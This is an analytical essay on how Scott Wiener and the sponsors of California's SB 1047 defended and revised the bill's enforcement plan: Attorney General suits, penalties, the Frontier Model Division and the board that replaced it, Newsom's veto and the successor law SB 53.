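# How Scott Wiener and the sponsors of SB 1047 defended and revised its enforcement plan

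## SB 1047, its author and its sponsors

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required the developers of these models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and report to the state, and it would have let the state Attorney General sue violators. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the fight was about enforcement, including who would police the developers, what the penalties would be, and whether the state could act before anything had gone wrong. Wiener and the bill's three sponsoring groups changed their positions on these issues as it moved through the Legislature.

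### Wiener and the three groups

In 2024 Wiener was a Democratic state senator for San Francisco, where many AI companies work. He had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee, which, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, arguably made him the legislator best placed to pass an ambitious AI bill with funding. He had published an outline of the bill the year before, as SB 294. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described a plan under which AI companies would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they would respond to any dangers, and face "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable risks. Wiener later said that the outline drew little comment. Heavy criticism came only in the spring of 2024, when the full bill was already moving through the legislature.

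In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that formally backs the bill and helps to shape it. Legislators who sign on are coauthors. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors of SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as its sponsors.

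The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, gave many of the detailed explanations of SB 1047. Encode Justice is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. Revanur testified for the bill at 19.

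Economic Security California Action, which committee records also list as Economic Security Project Action, became involved in AI out of concern about market power. Its letter in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, is about the power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over cloud computing and large models. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) praised the bill's safety testing but wrote more about CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill would have created for researchers and startups.

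### What the bill asked of developers

The bill applied only to a "covered model". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June 2024 text defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Anyone who further trained (fine-tuned) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new one. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations. From 2027 a state office could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million. The spring version had no dollar threshold, and it also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model above the computing threshold.

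"Critical harm" was the bill's name for the catastrophes it aimed at:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

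The definition excluded harm from information that was already public. People objected to much else in the bill, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said in June that nobody had raised objections to this definition with her.

The central document was the "safety and security protocol", a plan that each developer would write for itself. The plan had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm. It had to specify the tests that would support that assurance, when the developer would shut the model down, and how the plan could change. Enforcement would therefore depend largely on whether a developer's plan was good enough and whether the developer had followed it.

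Before training, a developer had to adopt the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess the model's capacity for critical harm and put safeguards in place, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. After that, it had to conduct annual reviews, submit declarations of compliance, undergo outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

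### The case for binding rules

Most large developers had already promised to do safety testing. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* mentions voluntary agreements with the White House and with government leaders in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The sponsors therefore had to explain why California should turn these promises into law. They gave their fullest explanation to the Assembly privacy committee on 18 June 2024. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) is a transcript of that hearing.

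Wiener began by telling the committee that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s, apart from the TikTok ban, and that the House majority leader had said a week earlier that he saw no significant AI legislation moving forward. Revanur concluded that responsibility now fell on California. Wiener granted that a single federal law would be better and that Congress could override the state if it ever passed one.

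Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce replied that federal agencies were already at work and that the state should wait for the results. Bauer-Kahan asked which of the federal measures anyone could enforce, and Daylami offered no example. The industry could have cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In April a coalition of trade associations had pointed out that the order required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their safety-test results. Wiener therefore overstated his point when he said at the hearing that nothing enforceable was coming out of Washington. Still, a duty to report test results is much less demanding than a duty to have a safety plan, and it rested on an order whose future was already "in doubt", according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale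 Artificial Intelligence*.

Wiener next argued that the pledges might not last. Even if every company meant to keep its word, he said, nobody knew who would be running it in a year or in five years, or how much pressure it would face to make a profit by then. Revanur said more bluntly that industry could not be trusted to regulate itself when safety cut into earnings. Wiener also cited the pledges as evidence that the bill was workable, since companies could hardly call testing impossible weeks after promising it at a summit in Seoul.

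Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI startup and spoke for Economic Security California Action, argued that relying only on promises like those Google, Meta and OpenAI had made in Seoul "would punish responsible actors who would lag behind in a race". A company that stops to test loses ground to one that does not, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill, gave the committee an estimate of that penalty. He said testing the models then available took less than ten weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million, or at most a few percent of a $100 million training run. The dollar figures support Wiener's claim that the burden was light somewhat more than they support Kagan's, though a few weeks may matter a lot to a company racing a rival to release.

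Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener cited data privacy and social media, where in his view legislators had waited until the damage was done. Kagan said the state should not wait for an AI Chernobyl.

The opponents at the table spent little time on any of this. They complained that developers would be held liable for what other people did with their models. The founder of a San Diego weather-forecasting company, whose own model the bill did not cover, feared that the big models small firms build on would become scarcer or disappear. Daylami listed liability for misuse by others and severe penalties among the Chamber's fundamental concerns. Wiener said the real objection "boils down to the liability piece". He was probably right, and if so the dispute was more about what the state could do to companies that didn't test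 their models than about whether they should test them.

The sponsors' letters contain little about enforcement. The Action Fund's letter in the April analysis collects warnings from scientists and officials, and its June letter asks for "sensible guardrails". Encode Justice lists four safeguards (testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on harmful uses and continued monitoring) and adds that leading companies already practise them. Economic Security California Action writes about prices and market concentration. In the passages that the two committees quoted, no sponsor mentions the Attorney General, the size of the penalties or the new state office that would oversee developers, though the full letters may have had more. At the June hearing, Wiener defended the choice of enforcer, while Revanur touched on liability only by saying that the bill would build on existing tort law, the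 body of law under which people sue for injuries. The sponsors' clearest statement on enforcement came two months later, when Calvin went through the changes to it one at a time in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the legislative history at LegiPlex.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
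| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee (new text 20 June) | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee (new text 3 July) | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee; Wiener's amendments announced (new text 19 August) | 11–3 |
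| 22 August | Further amendments on the Assembly floor | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

Wiener's press releases are off by one vote on each of the last two counts. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* lists 49–15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* lists 29–9.

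The bill lost votes as it became better known. One senator voted against it in May and nine did in August, even though Wiener had narrowed it considerably by then.

The first big rewrite came in June. Until then, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The privacy committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to do a risk assessment. The committee also replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition, required outside audits from 2028, and put a five-member Board of Frontier Models over the planned state office.

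The committee handled the amendments quickly. Its vice chair, Joe Patterson, described people reading them outside his office the day before the vote, and Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timing.

The committee mostly left enforcement for later. Its analysis records Wiener's promise to restructure that part of the bill with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the July text spelled out which acts were unlawful and let the state's Labor Commissioner sue as well as the Attorney General. The August text removed the Commissioner's power to sue and made larger changes, abolishing the planned office and limiting when the state could seek penalties.

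### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, because it applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading and that could keep pace with them.

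None of these reasons concerns the enforcers. The message never mentions the Attorney General, and it names the Board of Frontier Models only in its opening summary of the bill. Newsom agreed with Wiener in principle, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". Nothing in the message suggests that he vetoed the bill because of its enforcement plan as it stood after August, though this is limited evidence, since a governor who rejects a bill's scope has no need to discuss its remedies.

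Newsom's complaint about keeping pace is odd, because the final text required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, a provision he did not discuss. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed the criticisms while the bill could still be amended. He also returned to the argument from June that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

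In 2025 Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which is now law. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener summarised SB 53 as requiring the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and as protecting whistleblowers.

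## Civil suits by the Attorney General

SB 1047 relied mainly on the Attorney General (AG), California's elected chief law officer, to punish developers. The AG could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules and ask a judge to award money or issue orders. From April to August 2024, Wiener kept that design but changed what the AG could obtain from a developer whose violation had hurt nobody.

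### A suit under the spring text

Under the version of the bill that the California Legislature printed on 8 April, an Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the act "shall commence a civil action". This set a low bar for suing and, on its face, left no discretion. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a revision from later that month, softened the provision so that an Attorney General who "finds" a violation "may bring" a suit.

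Once in court, the AG could ask for:

- preventive orders, such as an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) or the deletion of the model and its weights, the trained numbers that make it work;
- damages for people the violation had hurt;
- a full shutdown of the model;
- a civil penalty, payable to the state, of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one, leaving out labor costs.

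A judge could grant the preventive orders only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The other remedies did not carry that condition. Damages require a victim anyway, but a judge could order a shutdown or impose a penalty without any showing of harm. If a developer skipped a test on a model that had hurt nobody and posed no imminent threat, the AG could therefore have sought a penalty of many millions of dollars, but not the model's deletion.

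The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read the condition more favorably to developers, as also covering damages and shutdowns. But they still listed the penalty separately, without the condition.

In an April article, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called SB 1047's penalties "excessively harsh" and singled out model deletion, while acknowledging that deletion required an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

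By 5 June Wiener had trimmed the remedies. That day's version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied the percentages only to the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices. This base was smaller because it left out data and other expenses, and it was easier for an outsider to estimate. Courts could not impose penalties for violations before 2026, or award damages for violations before July 2025. The bill also now defined the harm that would justify a preventive order as death or bodily harm, harm to property, theft of property, or an imminent risk to public safety.

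The penalties were still large. With the bill's new $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation was always above $10 million. A violation could also still be penalized even if it caused no harm.

### Wiener's defence

Wiener answered the charge that the bill was heavy-handed mainly by pointing to what it left out. It had no licensing requirement, and he told the June hearing that "you don't have to get permission from the government" to build or release a model, according to the CalMatters transcript. It gave private individuals and companies no right to sue under the act, so a developer would face one public plaintiff instead of thousands of private ones. He also argued that it did not impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm regardless of fault.

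He also argued that developers already faced broader liability under tort law. At a hearing on 2 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said people could already sue over a model that someone used to cause harm. The bill, he said, "actually defines a responsibility. Do this testing." He did not want to replace tort law, but he wanted developers to test enough that nobody would need it.

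The comparison with negligence law is fair in some respects. California's basic negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Anyone injured can sue a developer of any size under that rule, and there is no general cap on compensation. A suit by the Attorney General under SB 1047 would have had one plaintiff, applied to only a few very large models and carried capped penalties.

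A developer would have faced both negligence suits and suits by the Attorney General, because the bill added its duties to existing law and left other remedies alone. Until August, the bill let the Attorney General win a penalty without showing an injury, which a negligence plaintiff has to show. The bill might also have helped private plaintiffs, because California's Evidence Code lets courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. An injured person could have tried to use a violation of SB 1047 to raise that presumption, even without a right to sue under the bill itself.

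Wiener overstated his case more clearly in June, when he said that the AG could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened". Under the 5 June text, the AG could sue on finding a violation, and could win a penalty for any violation from 2026 onward without showing harm. Preventive orders did have a harm condition, but an imminent risk was enough to meet it, and the harm did not have to be catastrophic. Harm to property of any amount was enough, even if it fell far short of what the bill called a "critical harm".

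Wiener may have been describing the cases he expected an AG to bring. If so, developers had good reason to want the limit in the bill, because his expectations would not bind a future AG.

The July text did not settle the matter, since it left penalties available without harm.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against a developer before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic argued that companies and researchers were still working out how to prevent AI catastrophes, so the state was likely to get the details wrong if it dictated methods now. It wanted the bill to let companies find the best ways to prevent catastrophes and hold them responsible for any they actually caused.

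Anthropic's proposal to Wiener would have kept pre-harm enforcement for companies that failed to write, publish or carry out a safety protocol or made materially false statements about one, and for imminent catastrophic risks.

When Wiener announced his amendments in August, he said he had accepted some but not all of Anthropic's proposals and believed he had addressed the company's core concerns. Calvin's overview describes the change to penalties as a response to worries about "premature enforcement".

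The enrolled (final) text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) allowed the large penalties only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The percentages stayed at 10 and 30. Operators of computing clusters faced much smaller fines, starting at up to $50,000, even if the violation caused no harm and posed no imminent risk.

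The June version of the bill allowed injunctions only for harm or imminent risk. The enrolled bill listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies the Attorney General could seek for a violation, and no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion. Calvin explained that this brought the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrong that threatens irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

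Before the August amendments, the AG could penalise a harmless violation but needed harm or imminent risk to get an injunction. The amendments roughly swapped these conditions. The AG now needed harm or imminent risk for a penalty but could ask a judge, before any harm occurred, to order a careless developer to run its tests. A judge might well have refused if the AG could not show what injury the order would prevent.

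Wiener conceded more to developers on penalties than Anthropic had requested. Under his version, a company that wrote no safety protocol would have faced no penalty until its violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk, whereas Anthropic's proposal would have let the state take enforcement action immediately.

The bill's main financial threat now depended on harm or imminent danger. This fits poorly with the case Wiener and the sponsors had made in June against waiting for a disaster. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted a think tank's warning that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

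The sponsors could answer in part that developers' duties still applied before training and before release, and that the Attorney General could still act on an imminent risk. But someone would have to know about the risk, and the test a developer had skipped might have been the only way to find it.

The August amendments also made the penalties less useful as a deterrent by removing them in cases where no injury had yet occurred. Penalties add most in those cases, because nobody has a tort claim. After a disaster, victims can already sue, and the state's penalty would add little to what the developer owed. For a model that used $200 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $20 million, while some of the catastrophes the bill described involved at least $500 million in damage.

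The enrolled bill still gave the Attorney General other ways to recover money: damages, punitive damages under the state's usual rules, and attorney's fees. It also voided contracts by which a developer tried to shift its liability to users, and it let courts disregard a corporate structure that affiliated companies had set up to unreasonably avoid liability.

### From assurance to reasonable care

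Any suit over a developer's precautions would have depended on how much safety the bill required. Wiener lowered that standard twice. In early April, a developer seeking to escape most of the bill's duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. By June, it had to provide "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. The same standard applied to its safety protocol. In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

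Under the assurance standard, a developer has to be able to say, with some confidence, that its model will not pose an unreasonable risk. The new standard of care applies to the developer's conduct, and a company can be careful and still be wrong. Calvin described it as the most common standard in tort law, the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. He explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

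The enrolled bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its execution were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

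Most of this list dates from the spring. The Frontier Model Division was to use a similar list to draft model jury instructions, the standard explanations of the law that judges read to jurors. In the 8 April version of the bill, these instructions were for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, so the drafters were thinking about private tort suits as well as the AG's. Later versions referred to violations of the developer's duties under the bill, and made clear that the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, could decline to adopt the instructions.

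In August Wiener cut the division from the bill and wrote the considerations into the text, so judges and juries would have used them without waiting for an agency to draft anything. Anthropic had asked for a similar approach, in which the quality of a company's protocol would count as evidence of reasonable care after a catastrophe.

The comparison with other developers could have helped or hurt a company. A minimal protocol would have been hard to defend if the company's rivals tested thoroughly, but the same protocol would have looked normal if the whole industry was lax. The considerations were not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

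The list also dropped the earlier version's question of whether following the protocol might plausibly have avoided the particular harm. The Attorney General would still have had to connect the violation to the harm, because the enrolled bill allowed penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

The enrolled bill contained one duty that did not depend on reasonable care. It prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. On a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but misjudged the result could have broken this rule. This was not strict liability in the usual sense, because the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. But Wiener's claim that the bill punished only carelessness fits the testing duties better than this prohibition.

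Another August change addressed the industry's complaint about misuse by other people. A developer would be responsible only for critical harms that it caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If that person could have built the dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable.

### What skipping the tests would have cost

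Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model, and its only other expense is labor. In its protocol, the developer promises to run a set of tests before release. It then releases the model without running them, and nothing goes wrong.

Both the spring text and the enrolled bill required a developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", so skipping the tests would generally have violated either version. SB 53 has a similar duty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days of that year's session, a large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law as signed caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them.

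| Text | Maximum penalty if nothing goes wrong | Maximum penalty if the violation causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | $20 million, then $60 million for a later violation | The same |
| SB 1047, enrolled | None, unless the violation posed an imminent risk | $20 million, then $60 million for a later violation |
| SB 53, as signed | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

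Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have sued for an injunction requiring the tests, and perhaps recovered legal fees, but could have sought a penalty only if the release itself posed an imminent risk. Under SB 53, the same developer can owe up to $1 million, or half a percent of what it spent on computing. Publicly claiming to have run the tests could be a second violation, because the law prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework.

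SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 after a disaster, but it is stronger before one because it restores a penalty for breaking a promise even when nobody has been hurt. This is close to what Anthropic had been willing to accept in July 2024. The penalty is small because the Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while addressing opponents' concerns.

SB 53 is also easier to avoid. The duty to have and follow a framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. If the company in the example earned less, it would owe nothing for skipping the tests. SB 53 also sets no standard for how good the tests must be, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. SB 1047 would have made that harder, because a protocol with weak tests could have been evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

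### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a dispute much like this example arose the next month. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said its framework required those safeguards only in narrower circumstances. The AG's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows that promises companies write for themselves can be hard to enforce, because a company can more easily argue that it kept a promise if the wording is vague.

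The federal government could also end such suits. In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. The order could not cancel SB 53 by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The enrolled version of SB 1047 had included a provision that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

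## The Frontier Model Division and the bodies that replaced it

Versions of SB 1047 before August 2024 would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division (FMD). Developers would have sent the FMD their safety plans and reports, and it would have written guidance for them and advised the Attorney General about possible violations. To win a suit over a developer's precautions, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had handled a very large AI model carelessly, which few lawyers can judge without technical help.

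### What the division would have done

Wiener first placed the FMD inside the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computer projects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April summary already listed many duties for the FMD, including two that were gone by June: confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, and technical advice to the Legislature on AI bills.

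Under the June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached to its analysis, a developer would have sent the FMD:

- its safety and security protocol, with a new copy within ten business days of any change;
- a certification of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model, and another every year while the model stayed in use;
- reports of safety incidents.

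The FMD would have reviewed the certifications every year and published a summary of its findings. It would also have published anonymised versions of the incident reports, and issued guidance, reconsidered every two years, explaining the bill's duties in more detail. In addition, it would have described the kinds of AI incident likely to justify a state of emergency and appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare one.

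The bill required the Frontier Model Division to advise the Attorney General on potential violations but set out no procedure for doing so. Presumably, staff who spotted a weak certification or a worrying incident would have written to the Attorney General, who would then have decided whether to sue.

The FMD could not sue anyone. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) named only the Attorney General and, for some whistleblower violations, the Labor Commissioner as parties who could go to court. The FMD's listed duties gave it no power to fine a developer, order a shutdown or block a release.

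Developers would have funded the Frontier Model Division through fees, including one for each certification they filed, and the total could not have exceeded the reasonable cost of running the division. The fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the division could spend only if the Legislature appropriated it, so legislators could have withheld the money even while developers were paying the fees.

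### How its powers changed by July

In the spring version of the bill, the FMD's guidance was close to binding. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in its model had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the FMD's guidance, federal guidance and industry best practice. In June the privacy committee amended the bill so that developers only had to consider the guidance.

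The same amendments gave the FMD two new powers. It would accredit the outside auditors whose approval every developer would need from 2028. The earlier text had made accreditation optional. The FMD would also reset the bill's computing thresholds every year, starting by January 2027.

The committee's staff thought the 10^26 threshold could prove too high or too low. Models trained with a tenth as much computing might one day be dangerous. Or models at 10^26 might prove harmless, in which case paperwork about them would overwhelm the FMD while much larger models were in use.

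Staff were more worried about fine-tuning. The original developer was responsible for retrained versions of its model until the retraining reached the bill's fine-tuning threshold, which was almost a third of the minimum for training a covered model. Staff cited leaked figures, which they admitted might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior with roughly 200,000 tokens. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of retraining.

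The FMD's power over thresholds was limited because it could not change the $100 million minimum cost for newly trained models. Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least that much. If the true cost was close to $100 million, lowering the computing threshold would have added hardly any models, because smaller ones would have cost too little to qualify. The FMD could have exempted models much more easily than it could have added them. The fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost in June, so the FMD could have lowered it to make many more companies responsible for the models they modified.

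Because the FMD would now help decide who had to follow the rules and how strictly the state enforced them, the committee put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint, subject to Senate confirmation, one member each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community (people who release models for anyone to use and modify). The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. The committee also moved the FMD from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.

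Wiener dropped the accreditation scheme in July. The FMD would instead have issued guidance on how to conduct a good audit.

### Could the state have staffed it?

The case for a specialist office is fairly strong. An office that read every developer's safety plan each year would learn what normal practice looked like and could more easily notice when a company fell below it, while an attorney general who opens one investigation sees only that company's plan. Somebody also had to keep the rules current, because the Legislature could hardly pass a new bill every time the technology changed.

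Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin told Wiener at the June hearing that the Frontier Model Division was a good idea, but she doubted the state could staff it. According to the CalMatters transcript, she listed its tasks and said she knew from her work on cybersecurity how hard it was to hire people with that expertise.

Wiener agreed that this was a problem throughout government. He said the state would have to be willing to pay the salaries such people could command, but he thought the FMD's responsibilities were "quite doable". He pointed out that developers now only had to consider its guidance, and said he expected further changes to the office. He did not mention the fees, though they may have been his best answer, since they would have let the state charge developers for the experts it hired.

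Irwin suggested that Wiener narrow the list of functions for the state's AI regulators and look at the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The final bill gave the regulators fewer tasks and required their safety guidance and audit rules to be consistent with NIST's guidance.

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the Frontier Model Division (FMD) would be a new regulator with an "ambiguous and ambitious purview." It warned that the novel safety tests and benchmarks the FMD would develop might conflict with federal rules. In June, Daylami told the committee that the FMD had gained "expanded authority" to change the threshold for a covered model.

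The April complaint was partly justified while developers had to implement the guidance, but much less so once they only had to consider it. Daylami was right that the FMD's authority had grown, and the committee had said much the same when it created the board. But the Chamber gave little weight to the limits on the power over the threshold, and a fixed threshold would also have burdened industry if large models turned out to be harmless.

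### Where the duties went in August

Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division in August, as Anthropic had asked in its July letter. Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead". The table compares the July text with the enrolled bill.

| Duty | July 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Update the computing thresholds | FMD | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
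| Issue safety guidance | FMD | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Set standards for audits | FMD, as guidance | Government Operations Agency, as binding rules with the board's approval |
| Receive safety protocols | FMD | AG, with redactions (full copy on request) |
| Receive declarations of compliance and incident reports | FMD | AG |
| Review the declarations every year and publish findings | FMD | Nobody |
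| Publish anonymised incident reports | FMD | Nobody |
| Advise the AG on violations | FMD | Nobody |
| Advise the governor on AI emergencies | Committee appointed by the FMD | Nobody |
| Charge developers fees | FMD | Nobody |

The FMD's job of proposing jury instructions also lapsed.

Calvin described the first three duties in the table as the FMD's most important. All three involve making rules. The duties that disappeared mostly involved monitoring developers and reporting the findings to others.

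The board grew from five members to nine. Under the enrolled bill, the governor would appoint five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would appoint two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two more members. No member could have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated, so the industry member could not have been an executive with shares in a large AI developer.

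Board members were supposed to be free of outside influence, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. A governor could therefore have replaced a majority of the board, though the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements.

### Two ways of reading the change

When he announced the amendments, Wiener argued that enforcement had always gone through the attorney general's office. He said that removing the Frontier Model Division simplified the structure without significantly weakening the state's ability to hold bad actors accountable.

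Brian Chau, a critic of the bill, thought the removal was a trick. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he wrote that Wiener had renamed the division the Board of Frontier Models, so it was "eliminated in name only". He accused the Center for AI Safety of misleading people by advertising that the division had been eliminated.

Both men were saying that little had changed, and on enforcement I think the texts show otherwise.

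Chau was wrong that the division had been renamed as the board. The privacy committee created the board in June, and the July text contained both bodies, with the board supervising the division. The August amendments removed the division but kept the board. Chau had a better point about regulation in general, because state officials could still change the thresholds and issue guidance, and their rules for auditors would have become binding.

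Wiener was right that the Frontier Model Division could never have sued anyone. But without the division, the Attorney General would have lost the only body with a duty to help identify violations. The enrolled bill did not require anyone to read the declarations that developers filed, though the Attorney General's staff could have done so. Developers would also have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, so outside researchers might have noticed problems and complained. This would only partly have replaced the division's help, since outsiders would not have seen the redacted parts.

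Other August amendments made the Attorney General's job more technical, because a case could now depend on whether a risk was imminent or how a developer's protocol compared with its rivals'. The Frontier Model Division's staff would have been well suited to judge both questions.

### What expertise costs

The AG runs California's Department of Justice, and a 2025 estimate suggests what it would have needed. SB 69, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required the department to build its own expertise in AI by recruiting or training legal and technical staff. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), the department expected to need 28 positions, costing $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. It said it could not carry out the bill without new money.

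The second estimate was for a July 2025 version of Wiener's SB 53, which would have had the AG review incident reports, publish annual summaries and enforce the law. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports the department's estimate of eight positions, costing $1.1 million at first and then $2 million a year. The positions were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. The department said it could not absorb even this cost.

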